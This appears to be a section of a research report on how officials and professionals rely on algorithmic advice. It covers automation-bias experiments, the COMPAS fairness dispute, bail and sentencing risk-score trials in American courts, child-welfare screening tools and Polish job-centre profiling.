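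In this experiment, people with a moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with an index that combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% further up, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

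The advice was often right, though, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, out of those that either corrected or created one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The results for people with the most AI background are also based on few respondents. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored below 0.32 on an index from 0 to 1.

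In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to their summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice and the comparison group in 23%, but their text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. By either pair of figures, cadets switched roughly 40% less often.

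In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets also switched to a wrong answer on that advice less often than the comparison group did (3.9% of rounds versus 9.0%). Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

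Cadets seemed no better than the comparison group at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds, and the comparison group in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice. The percentages for cadets are out of 516 rounds, about the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's advice, so they had nothing to change.

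Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove that training made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets' training includes lessons on AI, and they scored higher than the comparison group on the AI index, averaging 0.41 against 0.25. They were also less inclined to think AI more accurate than humans. But the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. They took the test three years later, and all at one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and trust in AI, so something about West Point or the people it admits probably matters. It may not be the AI lessons, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the same analysis.

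The comparison between AI and human advisers agrees with the Dutch result. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the comparison group switched in 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant. By Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's standard, neither group showed automation bias, although both sometimes abandoned a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one.

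The description of the adviser did affect the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description gave no indication of its quality. Cadets could not have known that, and outside a laboratory a tested system should be better than an untested one. But officials who rely on such assurances still depend on how good the testing was.

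### American police and lawyers

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law, including lawyers, paralegals and a few judges. In the first of three experiments, participants read profiles based on real defendants and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a forecast from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their estimate. The forecast was the same whatever its source.

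Participants gave the algorithm's advice 6% more weight than the judge's. This resembles the preference for algorithms that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find, but participants had no contradicting evidence to ignore, and the description of the algorithm mentioned an analysis of thousands of past cases, which is a fair reason to listen to it. Overall, 79% of participants gave the advice, from either source, less than half the weight in their final estimate.

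The preference depended on the task. When participants considered a search warrant, a facial recognition match persuaded them as much as an eyewitness did, and both were slightly more persuasive than an anonymous informant. When they chose a prison sentence, they stayed closer to a recommendation from a probation officer or prosecutor than to the same recommendation from an algorithm or judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecast of what someone will do without accepting its recommendation about what should happen to them. Or participants may have found a call for leniency more convincing from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence.

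Here too, stated opinions often did not match behaviour. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave the algorithm's advice no weight.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Most of these experiments used a score or a one-line recommendation. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested suggestions like those a language-model chatbot would give on 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food benefits but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so that they could set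 the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

Without a chatbot, caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly. They averaged 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct) and 76% with the most accurate (96–100%). On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65%, though copying its answers would have given them 100%.

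Gosciak and colleagues call the second problem an "AI underreliance plateau". Once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, further improvements helped its users less and less. They suggest that caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, which would explain both errors.

### Advice that only confirms

The chatbot did change many answers, perhaps because few caseworkers had firm views on obscure benefit rules. Officials deciding whether a person is dangerous or dishonest often do have firm views, and for them the pattern among the Dutch police creates a dilemma. Officers who weigh advice against their own judgment can catch a faulty recommendation if it looks wrong to them, but one based on a prejudice they share will look right. If developers have removed that prejudice from the software, prejudiced officers will be inclined to override its fairer recommendations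 because these will look wrong to them.

In the extreme case, a benefits caseworker follows the fraud score only when it agrees with their own first impression, so they make every decision as they would have without the software. The score can then neither mislead a good caseworker nor correct a prejudiced one. The agency will see many overrides and may conclude that its staff are checking the system properly. A claimant whom the caseworker wrongly suspected may find a high score in the file that seems to confirm the suspicion, even though a low score would not have changed the decision.

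## Risk scores in American criminal courts

American judges tend to have firm views about defendants, and they have full legal authority to ignore a risk score. Researchers have compared judges' decisions with and without a score in two randomized trials. The best-known public test of the claim that algorithms are neutral also came from American criminal courts, in a dispute over a program called COMPAS.

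### What the scores use and what they predict

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, combines a defendant's criminal record with answers to a long questionnaire, which covers topics such as family, friends, work and drug use but does not ask about race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that COMPAS has 22 scales, and that the most widely used are those for the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one. Each of these two scales gives a score from 1 to 10. The scores are ranks, so an 8 means that the defendant is in the eighth decile of a comparison group, not that there is an 80% chance of a new crime. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

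The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is simpler, and its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for its development. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their charges and record, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

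A second step turns these scores into a recommendation, such as release on a signature or cash bail (money the defendant must deposit to go free). *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) points out that local officials choose which recommendation goes with which scores, though Arnold Ventures promotes the PSA as giving judges "objective and consistent data". Two defendants with identical scores can therefore be recommended for release in one county and bail in another.

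Neither tool predicts crime itself, because nobody has a record of all crimes. In a Utah trial, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) counted "new criminal activity" when police arrested or cited someone for an offence that can lead to jail. That measure misses uncaught offenders and includes innocent people whom the police arrest.

Suppose 60% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest five in six of its reoffenders, but they arrest only half of those in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 50% and 30%, although the true rates are the same. The distortion is probably worse for drug possession, where arrests depend on whom officers search, than for serious violence that victims report.

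### ProPublica against Northpointe

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

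| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score.

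Northpointe responded with the kind of comparison in the last row. A high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, found that COMPAS met a related standard called calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

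### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova showed that a tool with predictive parity must produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high-risk.

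The equation follows from counting alone, as an example with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 shows. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend. With an FNR of 0.4, the tool labels 60% of them high-risk, which is 300 people. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it, including 200 who do not reoffend. Since 500 defendants in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

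Now take 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 30%. The tool labels 300 people high-risk, including 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not. The false positive rate is therefore 120 out of 700, or about 17%. The tool treats both groups identically by Northpointe's standard, but a member of the first group who does not reoffend is still more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk.

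One way to equalize the false positive rates is to raise the second group's rate to 40%, but this would label 280 of its law-abiding members high-risk, and the label would then be right 39% of the time in that group and 60% in the other. Another way is to lower the first group's rate to 17%, but if the label stayed equally reliable, the tool would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders. The conflict would disappear only if the groups had equal base rates or the tool never labelled anyone wrongly.

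The Broward figures fit the equation. If the PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 44.9% for Black defendants. This gap can arise even if the risk score formula does not include race.

### Choosing between the measures

ProPublica measured how likely defendants who will not reoffend are to get a high score anyway, which is what such a defendant would want to know. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and Northpointe measured that. Both questions are reasonable, and no amount of data will settle which should take priority.

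The harm done by wrongly labelling someone high-risk depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. If those penalties were a year apart, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not have. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead, a wrong label would do less harm and might even help.

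Defenders of calibrated scores reply, with good reason, that a judge has to know what a score means, and that an uncalibrated 7 would mean a different level of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) adds that applying a single risk threshold to everyone best protects public safety, while equalising error rates generally requires different thresholds for different races. A court using different thresholds would detain some people of one race while releasing equally risky people of another.

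The strength of this reply depends on how accurately arrest records reflect offending. In the two invented neighbourhoods, a score calibrated to arrests would rate people in the first as more dangerous, although they offend no more often. A single threshold for the risk of arrest would then hold the two groups to different standards of conduct. Switching to equal error rates would not correct the records, and ProPublica's measure relies on the same kind of data. It counts offenders whom the police never caught as wrongly labelled if their scores were high and as correctly cleared if their scores were low.

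Some critics also objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates persisted when only scores of 8 or more counted as high. She also cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as harmful as flagging someone who would not reoffend. By the threshold formula for the fraud score, those ratios would justify flagging anyone whose risk exceeds 28% or 6%, respectively. Both thresholds are below the average risk of either group in Broward, so a court that applied either estimate would label a large share of its defendants high-risk. Few people would call that rule neutral, although it uses the same scores and changes only the judgment about harm.

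### Kentucky's recommendations

Judges can ignore a score, so its error rates do not by themselves determine who goes to jail. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money to release defendants with low or moderate scores. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

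Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change as a natural experiment. Judges had seen the predictions both before and after June 2011, so any change in how they treated low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones, would reflect the recommendation rather than new information about risk. Albright also made a second comparison using only cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%.

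Albright argues that recommendations influence judges because, if someone they release commits a violent crime, they can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. Porter's history of official numbers suggests the same motive, and the Kentucky data fit it well. But the data do not show that the judges deferred to an algorithm. The recommendations came from a reform by the state legislature, and judges might have responded as readily if the legislature had recommended release without mentioning scores.

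Much of the change did not last. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform earlier, found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law made the assessments mandatory. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The number of people who left jail changed even less, because some defendants can pay bail and others are held for other reasons. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool.

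The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores. Albright traces most of this gap to differences between judges rather than to selective adherence. Judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for anyone. A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a racial gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

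### Virginia's sentences

Virginia uses risk scores later, after conviction. Its legislature wanted to send fewer people to prison, so from 2002 judges across the state received risk scores for certain nonviolent offenders, with a recommendation that those at low risk get an alternative to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The 2019 version reported that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

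Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated them more leniently because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges continued to do so. These sentences would count as errors if measured only by predictive accuracy, but a judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give a lighter sentence because he or she deserves a second chance in the judge's view.

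The abstract of a lecture by Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) mentions racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them. Albright describes the Virginia result as similar to Kentucky's, with judges more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score.

### The trials in Dane County and Utah

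Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, an official called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature or must post cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers received the PSA and its recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where they saw it and 69.9% of cases where they did not. Showing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% rate overstates how much commissioners deferred to it. If no commissioner reacted by moving away from the recommendation, showing it changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone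 against it.

Such figures would mislead an agency that monitors its software by counting overrides, because most of the agreement came from officials and the software relying on the same criminal record. To measure how much a score influences officials, an agency has to know what they would have decided without it, and few agencies withhold the score in half their cases to find out.

When the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners who saw it imposed bail in 52% of cases, compared with 43% among those who did not. When it recommended release on a signature, commissioners who saw it agreed in 89% of cases, against 85% of cases without it. The two shifts cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants in each group had to post bail.

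It is harder to judge whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation solves part of this problem, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If one group has more safe releases, it must therefore have fewer unnecessary bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the commissioners' accuracy.

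They also estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did, especially on non-white defendants. Commissioners alone were clearly better if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a rearrest. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. For new violent offences, the equivalent ratio in the 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* was only 0.35. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners, but it saw only the facts that go into the PSA and is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

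The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), confirmed that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

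Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may predict poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have little effect on conduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail, and that the choice would not change anyone else's conduct, however accurate the score.

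*Triage Score* develops the second point into a general criticism of risk scores. A score estimates what someone will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. Two defendants can both have a 40% risk of rearrest, but bail might deter one and have no effect on the other. A judge who treats a high score as a reason for bail is assuming that bail would reduce that defendant's risk.

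In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release people without bail. They did so even though they decide from files, without a hearing or argument from lawyers, which might seem ideal conditions for relying on a score. The trial's figures imply that judges followed such a recommendation in 28% of cases when they saw it, and made the same decision in 20% of comparable cases when they did not. Overall agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points, almost exactly as much as in Dane County.

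In Utah, however, the judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA had been harsher than the commissioners. Both places used the same scoring formula, so the difference must lie in the defendants, the judges and commissioners, and the local rules that turn scores into recommendations.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA in 2014, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed other bail policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk assessment, so the result is better evidence for the reforms as a whole than for the score itself.

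### How lay people use the same scores

Court records rarely show how a score changed someone's thinking. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then at Harvard, studied this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked members of the public, recruited online, to read descriptions of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. They still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate the algorithm's predictions or their own were.

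Participants raised their risk predictions more in response to the algorithm when the defendant was Black, and lowered them more when the defendant was white. This would have widened the gap between predictions for Black and white defendants even if the algorithm had been fair by every definition.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), a larger experiment with 2,140 participants, measured predictions and decisions separately. Seeing a risk score made people's predictions more accurate, but it also made them give more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain. That shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The effect was small, the participants had no legal training, and nobody's liberty was at stake. But it suggests that risk scores can influence decisions in a way accuracy tests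 would miss, by drawing attention away from factors that have no score, such as a defendant's job or children.

The effect may be milder in real hearings. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County case in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured release. Using a score to break a tie is sensible if the score predicts well, but Griffin and colleagues' results suggest that the PSA predicted rather little in that county.

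### State v. Loomis and the written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a COMPAS score at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case that arose from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when imposing a sentence that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the developer's secrecy made it impossible to check how the program weighed its inputs, and because the score described groups rather than an individual.

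The court upheld the sentence, noting that the judge had other reasons for it. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any presentence report that contains the scores must include written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that the tool's designers did not intend it for sentencing, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised the possibility that it rates minority offenders too high.

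Each warning is accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who learns that scores may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, or whether the score of the defendant being sentenced is too high. Chouldechova's equation also shows that the findings of the studies in question might reflect unequal error rates in a calibrated score. If so, lowering every Black defendant's score would make the scores less accurate.

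Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 50 past cases to 878 American lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, and plainer language did not help. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for accuracy, made people follow the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

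Judges might respond differently, since they see the same warnings every week and know the law behind them, but repetition could also make the warnings easier to skip. In the flight simulator, reminders to verify had no effect, but lessons about which errors to expect helped. Telling a Wisconsin judge how often people with the defendant's score reoffended in Wisconsin would be closer to those lessons than a list of reasons to doubt the score would be.

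### Use in 2026

Risk scores remain common in American courts as a form of decision support. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for their first decision about release. *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024) listed Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey as using the PSA statewide. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) names Alabama, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing.

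Dane County began supplying the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, as a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, had announced. Four years later, the final report on the county's own trial found that the PSA had made no difference to any of the outcomes the county had hoped to improve.

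## How often officials overrule a score: child welfare, job centres and police protection

Few agencies will withhold scores from half their cases, as Dane County did, but many could count how often their staff overrule them. Such counts exist for several systems in daily use, and the rates vary widely. American child-welfare workers went against their software's strongest recommendation in about a third of cases, while Polish job-centre clerks changed the computer's result in fewer than one case in 25.

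### Allegheny County's screening score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker either "screens in" a report, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screens it out. The call worker has the caller's account and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in county records. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has usually also provided a score from 1 to 20.

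De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the score combines the predicted chance that the child will be placed outside the home with the predicted chance that somebody will report the child again. Both predictions use demographic data and the family's history with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services. The call worker sees the higher of the two scores or, if a report concerns several children, the highest score for any of them. Neither prediction is of abuse itself, since a placement depends partly on what the agency decides and a new report depends on who is watching the family.

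If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, leaving out reports that the law or an open case had already settled. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as its staff could handle. But the choice of families changed. Among reports that met the standard for the mandatory label, workers investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, as in the bail trials. The share of investigations in which the agency neither opened a case nor found one already open fell from 63% to 56%. This suggests that workers made better choices, although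 a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some values that were not zero. Workers had therefore seen some wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have displayed and checked whether the workers' decisions matched the displayed scores or the correct ones more closely. The accident allowed a test that researchers could not ethically have run as an experiment, because they would have had to show false scores to workers on a child-abuse hotline.

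Workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label, however low the displayed score was.

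Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of the reports with the mandatory label for investigation and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they did override mistaken labels more often. The label may not have caused all the investigations of wrongly labelled families, since most errors were small and many of those families probably had fairly high correct scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors partly because they could still open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired since then would catch the same errors.

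One weakness of the study is that the researchers calculated the correct scores later, when the records might have changed, for example because the county had identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation produced that information, the recalculated score would agree too closely with the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that such changes mattered less than the false zeros. A "correct" score is also only what the tool should have displayed, and the child may have been in more or less danger than it indicated.

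### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded that if Allegheny had followed the score automatically, the racial gap in investigations would have been larger than it was with workers making the decisions. The county then told them their data contained errors and supplied a better set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the new data.

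On the corrected data, a policy of automatically investigating every child with a high score would have covered 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The automatic policy would also have investigated more children overall, but a stricter cut-off would not have removed the gap, because 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children had the mandatory label, a difference of 11.7 points.

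Before the tool arrived, the workers had investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. They seem largely to have kept this pattern rather than corrected a biased tool, so the wider gap in the scores did not carry over into decisions. Whether the smaller gap is fairer depends on how much of the difference in scores reflects danger to children and how much reflects closer official attention to Black families, and neither analysis can separate the two.

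The corrected data reversed one result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because it judges workers on how well they predicted outcomes they were not trying to predict.

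### What caseworkers say when they see the score

Decision records show what workers did but not why. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county's tool scores the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. In a trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams opened it only after discussing the report and reaching a first view. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report on average, but some reports took one minute and others 40.

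The teams accepted scores that agreed with them, and Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone criticising a score that supported the team's decision. The teams ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The software displayed how often children with each score were removed from home, which was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for 20, the highest score. A team could have used these percentages to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, but the transcripts contain no discussion of them.

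When the teams disagreed with the score, they looked for what was wrong with it. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or to a parent's drinking, or that it missed context such as which parent's home the child actually slept in. Some objections were sound. The software did not use the current report, so a fresh injury could not raise the score. Others were guesses. Some caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to push the score up, but this tool did not use them.

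The Dutch police showed similar selective scrutiny in their survey experiment, but these teams were deciding real cases.

Only two decisions changed because of a score. One team took an ambiguous allegation of physical abuse more seriously because of a score of 16. Another team, after seeing a 20, asked colleagues to add new concerns about sexual abuse to an open case. Both changes were toward intervening. In a third discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision to screen a report out "because of the score". Ignoring a high score is much riskier for a caseworker than investigating despite a low one, because the caseworker would have to explain the decision if the child were later hurt.

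Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with so few reports this is weak evidence. Their estimate is consistent with a family scoring 15 having anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher odds of investigation than a family scoring 5. The transcripts are more convincing, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew about the cameras. The county has since updated the tool.

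### Polish job centres

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Clerks at almost 350 local job centres completed a 24-item questionnaire for each person. Eight answers came from the person's file, and the clerk chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. The software gave each answer up to 8 points and recommended a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, while those in profile III could get hardly any.

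Clerks at Polish job centres had the final say over a jobseeker's profile but rarely changed it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks changed the profile in just under 1 case in 100. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share of corrected profiles below 4%.

The clerks' working conditions explain much of what looks like extreme automation bias in these figures. According to AlgorithmWatch, most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change they had made. They also had to justify departing from the computer's recommendation, but not accepting it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the mental limits of staff and argues that policy, organisation, professional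 norms and technology also determine how well staff can oversee software.

The official figures also omit some of the clerks' discretion. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks sometimes entered answers with the resulting profile in mind. In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), Jędrzej Niklas describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk picks answers that lead to profile II and then accepts profile II, the statistics count this as agreement with the computer. The true rate of departures was therefore higher than the official one, but nobody knows by how much.

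It is also unclear what a wrong profile would have been. The law required help "appropriate" to each person's needs. Internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show that the labour ministry instead tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%, and expected the revision to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. Parliament and the public did not know about these targets. The ministry did no statistical analysis of people's needs, and did not try to estimate their chances of finding work. (Nor did it hit its targets. According to HIIG, 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.)

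The questions also contained debatable judgments. One asked what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "nothing" as a sign of a good attitude. One of those answers was working without a contract, although the Polish labour code requires a written one. The profile implemented a decision about how to ration a small budget, though it looked like an assessment of the person, so a clerk who accepted it was often not deferring to a prediction.

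Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes.

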